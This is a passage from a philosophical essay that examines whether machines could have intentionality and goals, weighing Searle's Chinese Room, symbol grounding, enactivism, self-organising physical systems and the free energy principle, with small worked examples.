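Some critics replied that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

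That answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him can. The same assumption fails for other properties. For example, a simulated games console can crash while the laptop running it carries on working. Similarly, a program the man runs in his head might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

Searle considered this version too. He replied that the Chinese subsystem would know only that one squiggle follows another, whereas the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants. He also argued that if an input, an output and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand something, since one can describe digestion as information processing. That is a fair objection to anyone who sets such loose conditions. But the two sides disagree about what the Chinese subsystem knows, and Searle's only evidence is how things seem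 to the man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, someone who rejects Searle's link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. The man's lack of any experience of understanding Chinese would then not be evidence either way.

Other critics suggested putting the computer in a robot, with a television camera and limbs so that it could see and act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, which hold that words and thoughts refer to things through causal links to the world. Searle pointed out that the reply concedes that a program alone is not enough for understanding, because it adds causes outside the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come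 from the camera and some that he sends out move the limbs. He doesn't know this, and he still only matches symbols by their shapes.

Suppose, though, that a man in a windowless hut does the arithmetic for the vent machine in the greenhouse. Slips come in from the sensors, he changes the numbers on some cards according to a rule book, and when a total is high enough he pulls a cord that opens the vent. He doesn't know that the slips have anything to do with warmth. On Dretske's account, nobody in the machine has to know that, because the numbers have their function as a result of how earlier pulls on the cord helped the leaves. Searle's answer is good against someone who expects the man to start understanding once the camera is attached, but much weaker against a theory that derives content from causes and history, since such a theory implies nothing about what the man knows.

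### What biological naturalism claims

Searle's biological naturalism holds that brain processes cause intentionality, which he takes to be an empirical fact, and that anything else that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. The view does not claim that only living things can think, although its name suggests that it does. Searle says that machines can obviously think, because people are machines, and that an artificial machine with nerve cells sufficiently like ours could think too. He thinks Martians might also have intentional states, even with brains made of different stuff. He treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll.

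Searle denies that running a program could be sufficient by itself for understanding, even if the program simulates a brain. He imagines a man operating a huge set of water pipes, in which every connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, and after all the right "firings" a Chinese answer comes out. In Searle's view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's firings but not their power to produce understanding. A computer might conceivably have that power because of its physical make-up, but then its understanding wouldn't come from the program.

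But Searle doesn't say what the right causal powers are. A chemist who suspects that a new pigment can replace chlorophyll can check whether the plant still makes sugar from light. The only comparable test for intentionality is behaviour, which Searle thinks can mislead. He admits that he would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved like a person, until he learned that a program controlled it. Jerry Fodor, responding to the paper in 1980, could see how a thought's causal connection to a tree might help to make it a thought about a tree, but he found it hard to imagine how being made of hydrocarbons could matter.

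Another of the 1980 commentators, John Haugeland, imagined a Chinese-speaking woman whose neurons have a coating that blocks the chemicals they normally use to signal to each other. A tiny demon works out which neurons would have fired and stimulates them. She goes on speaking perfect Chinese. If she no longer understands it, the reason must be that a demon now carries the signals, and it isn't clear why that should matter.

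### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Many philosophers have discussed a slower operation, in which a surgeon replaces a woman's neurons one at a time with devices that give the same outputs for the same inputs, until none of the original neurons is left. If the devices work, she behaves as before and still says that there is milk in the fridge. It would be arbitrary to pick one replacement as the moment when her belief stopped being about milk. It would be strange if the belief gradually lost its content while she still relied on it to find the milk.

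Critics object that chips differ so much from neurons that even the first replacement would fail. In *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024) answer with a more detailed version of the replacement argument, based on neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the structure and signalling of nerve cells. Their argument is about consciousness but carries over to intentionality. They imagine a baby with a degenerating cortex who receives a flexible chip that can adjust its own connections. The chip takes in signals from the limbs and speech muscles, along with sights and sounds from smart glasses and earplugs, and helps control movement and speech. It measures the child's blood sugar to regulate its own energy supply, and it learns with her as she grows up. Engineers later copy what such chips have learned in various patients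 and combine it in a robot. If every piece can contribute to a patient's conscious experience, they argue, there is no reason why the whole robot could not be conscious.

The step from the patients to the robot is the weakest. Artificial hips, heart valves and lenses work in living people, but a body assembled entirely from such parts would not be alive. At the earlier stage, if the child's thoughts about her mother remain about her mother while the chip takes over, then the parts of a brain that carry thoughts don't have to be living cells. That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the material matters in itself. But it doesn't show that she could have these thoughts without a living body, because she still has one.

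Searle didn't think that imagining an operation to replace a brain with silicon could answer the question. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he allowed that silicon might duplicate the brain's powers, but he also described a patient whose mind gradually disappears while she continues to give normal answers. The thought experiment makes the first outcome seem more likely but doesn't rule out the second.

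### Symbol grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Harnad agreed that manipulating symbols isn't enough for meaning, but he gave a more specific account of what is missing. He compared a purely symbolic mind to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. She looks up one string of characters and finds another, which she also has to look up. People who decipher ancient languages manage something similar, but they already know a language and a good deal about the world, whereas a purely symbolic mind would have to learn its first language from the dictionary.

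Harnad thought it was too easy to say that symbols get their meaning once somebody connects the computer to the world in the right way, because finding the right way is most of the problem. His own solution starts with the shapes that objects such as horses cast on the retina. The system forms analogue copies of these shapes, which he calls iconic representations. By comparing them, it can tell two horses apart. It can't yet recognise an animal as a horse, because the shapes that horses cast blend into those of mules and donkeys. To do that, it has to pick out the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them. Harnad calls the result a categorical representation and suggests that a neural network could learn it from examples paired with names.

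Once the system has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it can combine them. Someone who had never seen a zebra, but knew that it was a horse with stripes, could recognise one at first sight. Harnad's account requires this ability to combine symbols. An icon no more means a horse than a camera's image does, and a system that only produces "horse" in front of horses has a label with which it can't yet state anything. The symbols have meanings of their own only if the system can combine them into statements and can also discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to. Harnad concedes that even this doesn't guarantee that the system has subjective meaning.

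A machine with a camera and a learning network could in principle do everything on Harnad's list, so none of it requires life. But suppose the network classifies a donkey at dusk as a horse. The answer is wrong by the standard of the network's training feedback, and a person usually supplies that feedback or chooses its source. The arguments from life are attempts to find a standard that comes from the system itself.

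### Cells that rearrange themselves

Fitch (2008), in *Nano-intentionality*, looks for intentionality inside single cells. A eukaryotic cell, the kind that animals, plants and fungi have, rearranges its own material structure in response to damage, the location of nutrients, and other things that have happened to it. Fitch considers this behaviour directed at a goal of the cell's own. He calls the capacity nano-intentionality, a microscopic form of aboutness far simpler than a human thought, and argues that it is a necessary building block for thought because neurons have it. According to Fitch, no existing computer or computer component has this capacity.

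Fitch's word "existing" leaves open whether future non-biological systems could have intentional states. If the relevant difference is that cells rebuild themselves and transistors don't, engineers would need to make components that rebuild themselves. That may be extremely difficult, but the difficulty is practical. The chip in the replacement story already goes some way towards this, since it grows and adjusts its connections as the child grows.

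It is also uncertain how much aboutness a cell's rearrangements have. When a cell patches a hole in its membrane, an external event has caused a change inside it, as the definition of intentionality as internal connection requires. But a fuse also changes when a surge passes through it. Fitch's cell differs from the fuse because the change benefits the cell, so a repair can succeed or fail. But a failed repair isn't yet a false belief about the hole. Nor is it obvious that a brain can have intentional states only if its cells have a simpler kind. A choir can sing in harmony although no single singer can, and the claim that aboutness is different needs separate support.

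### How things come to matter to an organism

Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana described living cells as autopoietic, meaning that they continuously produce the parts that compose them. A cell's metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's ingredients together. Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson used this idea to explain how anything can matter to a system. Their standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar is food only because organisms use it to keep producing themselves, and it would be food for them even if no designer or observer had ever existed. This view, called autopoietic enactivism, therefore offers a standard of correctness that does not come from outside the system.

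Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that autopoiesis doesn't provide such a standard by itself, because a system either produces itself or it doesn't. Suppose a cell dies when its energy reserve reaches 0. It drifts into nutrient-poor water, and its reserve falls from 8 to 3. The cell is still just as autopoietic as it was at 8, and it does nothing in response to the drop. It recovers if the current carries it back to nutrient-rich water and dies otherwise. Death would be a failure, but short of death nothing is better or worse from the cell's own point of view, so it makes no sense to say that the cell is hungry or in danger.

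Another cell might have a mechanism that responds to its falling reserve and makes it swim away when the reserve falls to 5. Di Paolo called this capacity adaptivity. Before an adaptive system reaches the limit of what it can survive, it can distinguish changes that bring it closer to that limit from changes that take it further away, and it can act to reverse its approach. Poor water is therefore bad for this cell while it is still alive. Thompson and other enactivists accepted the addition and now usually explain an organism's ability to make sense of its surroundings by autopoiesis and adaptivity together.

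The result accounts for a simple kind of error. The bacterium *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. By the bacterium's own standard, this wastes energy. But as with the frog and the lead pellet, it is unclear whether its internal state meant "food here" or only "this kind of molecule here". Survival explains why some outcomes are bad for an organism, but that isn't enough to give its states definite content.

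Some enactivists respond that simple organisms' states have no content to determine. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that these organisms are directed at things without representing them, and that content comes only with language and shared cultural practices. Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, also separates directedness from representation. He attributes directedness to whole agents and representation to their mental states and the mechanisms behind them. On his account, an agent without representations can be directed only at things that exist, so a bacterium can pursue sugar, but only a creature with the right kind of neural architecture can think about Superman. On either view, being alive doesn't by itself give a system beliefs. Beliefs can be far removed from the needs of staying alive, since people have beliefs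 about dinosaurs that make no difference to their survival, and hunger strikers act on beliefs that endanger it.

Schlicht also objects to treating cognition and life as the same thing, partly because that would exclude artificial intelligence by definition. Enactivists can answer that they have a reason to exclude it, because a robot with a flat battery stops until somebody charges it, whereas a cell that stops producing itself falls apart. This contrast is real but not absolute, since a dried-out tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can survive for years with almost no metabolism and revive in water. Varela himself recognised a wider property, autonomy, which a nervous system can have by maintaining its own organisation, even though it doesn't make its own parts as a cell does. If this kind of autonomy is enough for things to matter to a system, the open question is whether a machine could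 have it.

### Regulation without metabolism

*Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* (2025) tries to keep the enactivists' standard of success and failure without requiring biology. It starts from feedback, in which a system detects that a variable has left its acceptable range and acts to bring it back. On this account, that range determines what counts as success, and the system's activity is about whatever the system has to counteract.

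The paper sets six conditions to avoid crediting every regulator with intentionality. The system must maintain its own organisation, use error signals to correct itself, and have variables whose stability counts as success. It must apply the same principle in varied circumstances with suitably different responses, and its settings must change with experience. Finally, it must have enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. For example, a greenhouse controller that can only open a vent can deal with heat but not frost.

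A thermostat fails because it can't learn and has too few responses, although the paper also uses it to illustrate the simplest form of regulation, which has an extremely thin kind of aboutness. Large language models running on their own fail because their outputs don't feed back into control of an environment. Programs that learn from rewards come closer to having intentional states, on this account, because they change their behaviour in response to errors and may predict disturbances.

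Reward learners are an awkward example, though. The paper counts a reward balance among the variables that such a program keeps stable, but the program doesn't depend on that balance to exist, since the same code keeps running if it falls to zero. An enactivist would say that the program fails the condition about maintaining its own organisation, which is what made the standard the system's own. The paper's claim also changes in strength. It first describes regulatory intentionality as quasi-intentionality, a functional analogy to the real thing, but concludes that feedback and adaptive control may amount to minimal forms of genuine intentionality. The six conditions are useful for comparing machines, and they show that a machine can be adaptive without metabolism, but not that anything matters to it.

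### Estimating one's own fitness

Van Hateren takes the standard from evolutionary fitness, an organism's tendency to survive and reproduce. His conjecture that organisms contain an internal estimate of their own fitness, discussed earlier as an answer to Swampman, includes a mechanism that explains how the estimate could be about something. The organism's actual fitness is f, and its internal estimate is x. The organism's structure is always changing slightly at random, partly because molecules move at random. A low x speeds up these random changes in structure, and a high x slows them down.

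For example, suppose an organism switches back and forth between a form that suits its surroundings and a form that doesn't. If x is accurate, the organism might have a 10% chance of leaving the good form on any given day and a 50% chance of leaving the bad one. It will then stay in the good form for 10 days at a time on average and in the bad one for 2, so it spends

10 / (10 + 2) = 83%

of its time in the good form. With the same chance of leaving each, it would spend only half its time there. The organism doesn't need to know in advance which changes will help. But if x is the wrong way round, it will spend 83% of its time in the bad form. According to van Hateren, computer simulations that he published in 2015 showed that organisms with a controlled rate of change outcompete those with the best fixed rate when the environment varies.

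The relation between the estimate x and fitness f is one-sided, unlike an ordinary correlation. Having x benefits the organism only if x resembles f, whereas f is the organism's fitness whether or not x exists. Van Hateren therefore says that x is about f and not the reverse. To explain how intentional states can be about particular objects, he divides the estimate into components that correspond to the factors affecting fitness, such as a source of food or a predator. A component may correspond to the wrong factor, or to one that doesn't exist, and still be directed at something because of its role in the overall estimate. Two components may also have the same object, as when someone thinks of the morning star and the evening star as different things although both are Venus.

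This account is more precise than the enactivists', but it still doesn't settle whether the frog's state is about food or about small dark moving things. Van Hateren expects the components to match factors that tend to change together, and in a pond these two do.

Van Hateren maintains that this kind of estimation doesn't occur in parts of nature unrelated to life. His derivation uses survival, reproduction, random variation and an internal estimate, none of which requires carbon chemistry. If machines built varied copies of themselves and could die out, they would have fitness in his sense, and an estimate of it could be useful to them. One might reasonably call such machines alive, but then engineers could build life. Present machines are very different. A phone may estimate how long its battery will last, but the number of phones like it depends on a factory's orders.

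### Whether relevance is beyond computation

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue for the stronger claim that no algorithm could have what organisms have. They begin by distinguishing small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a chess program's, somebody has already defined the pieces, the moves and what counts as winning. An organism lives in a large world, where an indefinite number of things might matter and most cues are ambiguous. Before it can solve a problem, it has to work out what the problem is. They call this relevance realisation and attribute it to every organism, including bacteria. What is relevant depends on the organism as well as on its surroundings. For example, a paramecium and a porpoise both swim in water, but the paramecium has to drill through something like syrup, whereas the porpoise hardly experiences the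 stickiness.

Relevance also depends on goals, since a feature of a situation is relevant if it helps or hinders something the organism is trying to do. Jaeger and colleagues argue that an organism has goals because it manufactures itself, and motivation because it can die. In their view, an algorithm has only the purposes that people have given it, and it never has to determine what is relevant in its small world. They conclude that agency and cognition are not fundamentally computational, although computers can simulate parts of them.

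Jaeger and colleagues' central reason is that an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities in its surroundings continually shape one another, so none of them can be specified first. But circular dependence alone doesn't stop a computer from solving a problem. If x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2, a program can start with both at 0 and recalculate them in turn, getting x = 1, y = 1.5, x = 1.75 and y = 1.875, with both values approaching 2. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that somebody chose x and y beforehand, whereas organisms come to deal with variables that nobody specified in advance. The disagreement is then about novelty. They say that algorithms can't identify problems that their rules haven't coded "explicitly or implicitly", but "implicitly" makes this hard to test. If a trained network picks out a feature that no programmer had thought of, one can always say that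 it was implicit in the rules.

Even if the paper is right about algorithms, it doesn't follow that only naturally evolved organisms can be agents. The paper defines machines as physical implementations of algorithms, so its claim that machines can't be agents applies only to those implementations. An artificial cell that manufactured its own parts wouldn't be a machine under this definition, and the argument doesn't rule out its having goals. Searle's argument is also about programs, but the paper, unlike Searle, offers an account of what a program lacks.

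*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) describes how a machine could have part of interoception, an organism's sensing of its own internal condition, such as its heartbeat or temperature. The machine might sense its battery charge, heat or the strain on a motor, and the physical origin of these variables matters less than their function. The machine has to meet four measurable requirements: it must track the variables, keep them within limits despite disturbances, change its subgoals when they drift, and track its own uncertainty and let that affect how it learns, explores or decides.

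In one version, the machine subtracts a cost for poor internal condition from the reward for its task:

reward = task reward − λ × internal cost.

Suppose a delivery would earn a robot 5 points but overheat its motor, which carries an internal penalty of 10, while resting scores 0. If λ, the weight on the penalty, is 0.2, the delivery scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the robot sets off. If λ is 1, the delivery scores 5 − 10 = −5, so the robot rests. Candia-Rivera suggests that such a penalty may stop success at the task from making up for severe internal instability. But subtracting the penalty doesn't guarantee this, because with λ at 1 the robot would still overheat its motor to make a delivery that earned 20 points.

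Candia-Rivera says that these machines lack existential concern and lived significance, and he offers the four requirements as empirical criteria, not as conclusions about what the machines really are. The robot in the example can come to harm, because a hot enough motor will burn out, but it lacks a temperature setting based on that harm. An engineer typed in the number, which may have little to do with the temperature at which the motor fails. If she types 120 degrees when the motor can stand only 95, the robot will keep itself hot enough to destroy the motor. Evolution can also give an animal bad limits, but animals with very bad ones tend to leave few descendants. The robot would be more like an animal if it learned its limits from damage to its own motor, and if losing the motor also meant losing the ability to keep itself running.

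## Physical and statistical theories of goal-directedness in self-organising systems

If a draught flattens a candle flame, the flame returns to about its old height when the draught stops. The interaction of wax, heat and air determines that height, without anyone setting it. Many physical systems likewise return to a state determined by their own dynamics. Some scientists have looked in such systems for a kind of directedness that needs no designer and may not need life either.

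### Goals as attractors

Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as an attractor of a system far from equilibrium, one sustained by a flow of energy or matter. On this view, a goal requires neither conscious intention nor a cause that acts backwards from the future. Heylighen uses it to explain five features that earlier authors had used to try to define goal-directedness. A goal-directed system reaches the same end from different starting points (equifinality) and by different routes (plasticity). It keeps heading for that end when something disturbs it (persistence), its parts work together (concerted action), and any deviation sets off changes that reduce it (negative feedback).

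Even a system with one variable has some of these features. Suppose that x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³.

The rate is 0 when x is −1, 0 or 1, so x can stay at any of these values. At 1.1 the rate is 1.1 − 1.331 = −0.231, which brings x back down, and at 0.9 it is 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, which brings x back up. So 1 is an attractor, and −1 is another for the same reason. But 0 is not an attractor, because the slightest push sends x away from it.

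If a disturbance pushes the system from 1 to 0.2, the rate becomes 0.2 − 0.008 = 0.192, so x climbs. It reaches 0.49 after one unit of time, 0.83 after two and 0.97 after three. A slightly harder push, to −0.2, gives a rate of −0.192, and x settles at −1. The basin of attraction of 1 consists of all positive starting values, since they all lead to 1. Heylighen says that a system automatically compensates for disturbances only as long as it stays within the same basin.

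Whether the system failed when it settled at −1 depends on its goal. It failed if the goal was 1, but succeeded if the goal was to reach either attractor. One could also say that the push gave it a new goal. The equation gives no reason to prefer any of these descriptions, because 1 and −1 play the same role in it. An engineer who wanted 1 would call −1 a fault, but only by the engineer's standard. It is also hard to find any content in the system's state. At 0.2 the system is moving towards 1, but nothing in it stands for 1 or for the distance still to go.

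Bedau raises an older objection to theories of this kind in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasting a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which has a goal, with a pendulum returning to rest, which doesn't. Heylighen's requirement that the system be far from equilibrium excludes the pendulum, which stops when it runs out of energy. But the requirement isn't part of the equation, which could equally describe a marble rolling through thick syrup into one of two hollows. The requirement also fails to exclude the candle flame. Bedau explains the difference between the woodpecker and the pendulum in terms of value, since grubs are good for a woodpecker but coming to rest does a pendulum no good.

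Heylighen's group explains what is good for a system in terms of its own survival. In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) study networks of chemical reactions that form self-maintaining organisations. Such a network produces no new kinds of substance and replaces whatever it uses up. For example, substance A might help to turn raw material into B, B might help to make C, and C might help to make A, while all three slowly decay. This network can recover from losing all its C, because the remaining B helps to make more, but it cannot restart after losing all three substances.

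According to Center Leo Apostel's project page *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)*, every such organisation has the goal of maintaining itself from the moment it exists. In the group's simulations, organisations appeared spontaneously once a network was large and complex enough, although the group was still looking for the exact thresholds. The group wants its account to cover artificial and social systems as well as living ones.

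This gives one attractor a special importance, because outside its basin the system no longer exists. But a system can't fail to pursue a goal it has merely by existing, at least while it lasts, which was Di Paolo's complaint about autopoiesis. Barandiaran and Rama avoid the problem by describing a goal as a temporary attractor in an animal's sensing and moving, connected through means and ends to the maintenance of the whole. Reaching for a cup might be such a goal, lasting until the hand closes. The reach can go wrong because other activities depend on it. The standard of correctness then comes from self-maintenance, and the attractor explains only why the hand keeps moving towards the cup.

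### Convection rolls and what drives them

Synergetics, founded by the physicist Hermann Haken, studies how large numbers of components form joint patterns. Its standard example is a thin layer of liquid on a hot plate. When the bottom is only slightly warmer than the top, heat passes upwards by conduction. Above a critical temperature difference, the liquid begins to turn over in regular rolls. The temperature difference is the control parameter. The strength of the rolls is the order parameter, a single quantity that replaces a description of countless molecules. The rolls carry heat upwards more effectively than conduction, so they tend to reduce the temperature difference that caused them. In 2007, Haken and the psychologist Wolfgang Tschacher argued that this makes the pattern functional, and that it may therefore look intentional.

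Tschacher, in *Intentionality*, a later encyclopedia chapter, expresses the idea in two equations:

dn/dt = c × n

c = c₀ − a × n

Here n is the strength of the pattern, c₀ is the external driving, a measures how strongly the pattern counteracts that driving, and c is the driving that remains. With c₀ = 2 and a = 0.5, a faint pattern of n = 0.1 leaves c at 1.95, so the pattern grows. At n = 2, c has fallen to 1, and at n = 4 it is 0 and growth stops. If more heat raises c₀ to 3, the pattern settles at n = 6.

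Tschacher finds two features of intentionality in this loop. The first is aboutness, since the pattern responds to the control parameter and in a weak sense represents it, as photographic film represents the scene in front of the lens. The second is functionality, meaning that the rolls also act back on what they represent, which film does not do. Tschacher also considers it mind-like that such systems condense a great deal of detail into a few quantities, recover from disturbances and need no supervisor. He still calls them only proto-intentional, meaning that they behave as if they were intentional. He thinks the comparison works for drives and wishes, because the pattern concerns whatever energises the system, but not for conscious experience or the belief that a unicorn is grazing in the garden.

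Even a drive can be directed at something that doesn't exist, as when a thirsty man in the desert sets off towards water that isn't there, and Tschacher himself says that an intentional state can be about something fictitious. But rolls can't be about a heat source that doesn't exist, because without heat there are no rolls. The closest they come to an error is a delay. Suppose that c₀ drops from 3 to 1 while the pattern is still at 6. Then c is 1 − 3 = −2, and the pattern weakens until it reaches 2, but in the meantime it is too strong for the present heating. One could call this a misrepresentation of the present heat or an accurate trace of the heat a moment ago, and the equations fit both descriptions. The light-and-warmth unit had the same problem.

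The rolls also differ from an animal in that, if nobody keeps the plate hot, they speed up the loss of the temperature difference that sustains them. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, regard this tendency as typical of single self-organising processes. They propose that two such processes can be linked so that each produces conditions that both support and limit the other, which stops them from using themselves up. Such a pair would at least preserve something, so it is a better candidate for having a goal than the rolls are.

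### From nickel spheres to believers

beim Graben (2024), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, starts from a more lifelike example. At Argonne National Laboratory, the physicists Snezhko and Aranson floated tiny nickel spheres on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres rotated, stirred the water and assembled into chains, and the chains assembled into "snakes" that pumped water out at both ends. When one end pumped harder than the other, or a plastic bead blocked one end, the snake began to swim. It picked up loose spheres as it went, grew longer and sped up. People who watch it find it hard not to call it a hungry predator, although physicists fully understand it in terms of mechanics, magnetism and fluid flow.

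beim Graben wants to know what a system needs before Dennett's intentional stance works on it, and what more it needs to really have beliefs. His answer relies on contextual emergence, the idea that a lower level of description provides necessary but not sufficient conditions for a higher one. The rest comes from a context in which something remains stable. For example, a gas can't have a temperature without moving molecules, but their motion amounts to a temperature only in the context of thermal equilibrium. He applies this idea in four steps.

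The first step leads from molecules to the laws of fluids. It requires each small volume of liquid to be close to its own equilibrium, and the physicist has to decide whether friction matters. Leonhard Euler's equation left friction out, and beim Graben reports that the pipes Euler designed with it for the fountains at Sanssouci all cracked. The second step leads from these laws to a particular pattern, such as a snake of nickel spheres. The pattern's organisation has to remain stable when its parts change places, as it does when two of the snake's spheres are swapped.

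In the third step, the pattern becomes an intentional system in Dennett's sense. An outside energy source must drive the pattern, and the pattern must have more than one way of getting rid of the energy. Here beim Graben appeals to a restated second law of thermodynamics, according to which systems pushed away from equilibrium use every available means to resist. The snake uses the most effective one, swimming, and in that sense behaves rationally. The fourth step leads to "true believers", systems that count as having beliefs regardless of who is observing them. Such a system must be able to take the intentional stance towards itself and towards those who take that stance towards it.

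The third step rests on a claim that Tschacher has since left open. In 2007, he and Haken wrote that the most efficient pattern wins, but he writes in the later chapter that nobody has shown this in general. His supporting example is that four-legged animals tend to use the gait that takes the least energy, and evolution may explain that without any general law of physics. The snake is also a poor model of hunger. A hungry animal usually eases off after a meal, but the snake goes faster the more it has eaten, so an observer who attributed hunger to it would make wrong predictions.

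The fourth step excludes the snake, which can't attribute beliefs to anyone. It probably excludes babies and many animals too, and it is odd to deny that a dog can believe its lead is in the hall just because it has no beliefs about its owner's beliefs. The step is also circular as an explanation of aboutness, because attributing a belief to somebody already requires being in a state about something. The explanation is like a recipe for candy that lists candy as an ingredient, to use Dretske's example. The circularity may not bother beim Graben, since he finds an observer at every level of the hierarchy and concludes that true believers are real observers.

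### Free energy and surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle describes directedness in terms of probability. A living thing stays within a small share of the states its matter could be in. Human body temperature, for example, stays close to 37 °C. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of a state's probability, so a human body at 30 °C is in a very surprising state. Wiese (2024) explains in *Artificial consciousness* that a system must keep its surprise low to remain the kind of thing it is.

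The principle applies to systems with a boundary. The outside world affects the inside through sensory states, and the inside affects the world through active states. A scientist can then treat the internal states as encoding probabilities for what is outside. Free energy measures how well the system is doing:

free energy = surprise + mismatch,

where the mismatch is the gap between the encoded probabilities and the ones that the evidence supports.

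Suppose a greenhouse is warm half the time, and a sensor is on with probability 0.9 when the greenhouse is warm and 0.1 when it is cold. The sensor is then on half the time, so the surprise when it comes on is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Given that the sensor is on, the probability that the greenhouse is warm is 0.9. If the system's internal state encodes 0.5 instead, the mismatch is 0.51, and the free energy, which is the sum of the surprise and the mismatch, is 1.20. If the internal state changes to 0.9, the mismatch disappears and the free energy falls to 0.69. To reduce it further, the system has to act to get input that is less surprising. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both work by reducing free energy.

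The mismatch may not provide the standard of correctness that the attractor lacked, even though the encoded probability can now be wrong. Wiese regards the principle as a neutral redescription of physical processes, not as a substantial hypothesis about a system's internal states. Even if a scientist can match an internal state to the probability of warmth, the system may not use that state as an estimate of warmth.

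### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) uses the theory to distinguish three kinds of behaviour. Behaviour is reactive if the system responds without anticipating anything, as a thermostat does. A program that looks up the best move for each situation in a table is also reactive, even if it learned the table from rewards. Behaviour is sentient if the system chooses its actions by predicting what it will sense as a result, which insects might do. Behaviour is intentional if the system also works towards a particular future state, as mammals might. "Sentient" here doesn't imply feeling, and some scientists objected to the word for that reason.

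The two more advanced kinds have similar formulas. For an action u, the probability that the system chooses it is

sentient: P(u) = σ(−G)

intentional: P(u) = σ(−G − H),

where σ turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. G is the expected free energy of the action. It consists of risk, which is how far the predicted sensations differ from the preferred ones, and ambiguity, which is how little those sensations would reveal about the world. H is an extra cost for actions that lead away from the intended state.

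A robot in a maze might have G = 1 for turning left and G = 1.5 for turning right. Without a goal, its probability of turning left is 62%. If the left corridor is a dead end and H adds 5 to the value for turning left, the probability drops to about 1%. To calculate H, the robot works backwards from the goal. It marks every place from which it could reach the goal in one step, then every place from which it could reach those in one step, and so on back to its current position. In one of the paper's examples, on a grid of 100 places, the shortest route found this way takes 12 steps.

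The goal here is a hidden state, which the agent has to infer from what it senses. This is much closer to ordinary intentionality than a convection roll is, because the agent could be wrong about where it is and plan a useless route. It is less clear that the goal belongs to the agent. Friston and colleagues note that programmers usually write it in by hand, although a system can also learn it. They also accept that, under their definition, a baby can't act intentionally because its model of hidden states isn't precise enough. This is a strange consequence, since a baby going after a rattle seems to be acting intentionally. The definition seems to describe a demanding kind of planning, and there may be simpler ways of having a goal.

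### Cultured neurons that play Pong

The distinction between the three kinds of behaviour was partly a response to an experiment by Brett Kagan and his team, who grew brain cells in a dish and connected them to a version of the video game Pong. They called the system DishBrain. According to *Playing Brains*, each array of electrodes held about a million cells, which came from rodent embryos or human stem cells. Electrical signals to one region of the culture conveyed the state of the game, and activity in other regions moved the paddle.

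It was hard to know how to teach the cells, since nobody knows what neurons in a dish find rewarding. The free energy principle implies that they should avoid unpredictability, so when the paddle missed the ball, the experimenters gave the culture either random noise or no stimulation. The team's paper, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), reports apparent learning within five minutes of play, which did not occur in the control conditions. To learn over time, the culture needed structured feedback about the results of its actions. Friston and colleagues say the culture managed short rallies after a few minutes.

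They then simulated the experiment. Their virtual court was 5 by 6 squares, which gave the agent 30 on-or-off inputs, and the paddle could move left, move right or stay still. The agent had to learn that it controlled the paddle, and it had no goal of hitting the ball. Over 512 time steps, it learned that misses lead to unpredictable input. It then avoided misses, which made it look as if it was trying to win. On a harder court of 8 by 4 squares, this agent struggled. A second agent, which had hitting the ball as its intended state, mastered the harder court in under three minutes of simulated play. The paper concludes that the cultures may be sentient but not intentional.

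That conclusion depends on how closely the cultures resemble the first agent, and nobody has established this by finding predictions in the dish. The simulations aren't a fully independent check on the experiment either, since Kagan is an author of both papers. A simpler possible explanation is that noise changes the connections between the cells, while regular stimulation leaves them as they are. The connections would then keep changing until the culture happened to hit the ball, and would tend to stay that way, much as van Hateren's organisms stay longer in forms that suit them. Such a culture would form internal connections in response to external events without predicting the consequences of its actions.

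On either explanation, if the experimenters had delivered the noise after hits, the culture should have learned to dodge the ball. Hitting the ball was therefore the experimenters' goal, and the culture's own goal, if it had one, was to avoid noise. The classification also treats the living neurons as merely sentient and an ordinary computer program as showing intentional behaviour, which is the opposite of what the arguments from biology suggest. Anyone who accepts these definitions can't also say that only living systems have goals in this sense.

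### Evolution and a cup of tea

If reducing free energy is enough for having a goal, far too many things have goals. Beni and Friston (2024) address this problem in *Carving teleology at its joints*. Scientists can describe natural selection as reducing free energy, because populations come to fit their surroundings as if they were correcting bad predictions. The same mathematics applies to a cup of tea as it cools to room temperature. Yet few people think that evolution has a goal, and even fewer think that a cooling cup of tea has one.

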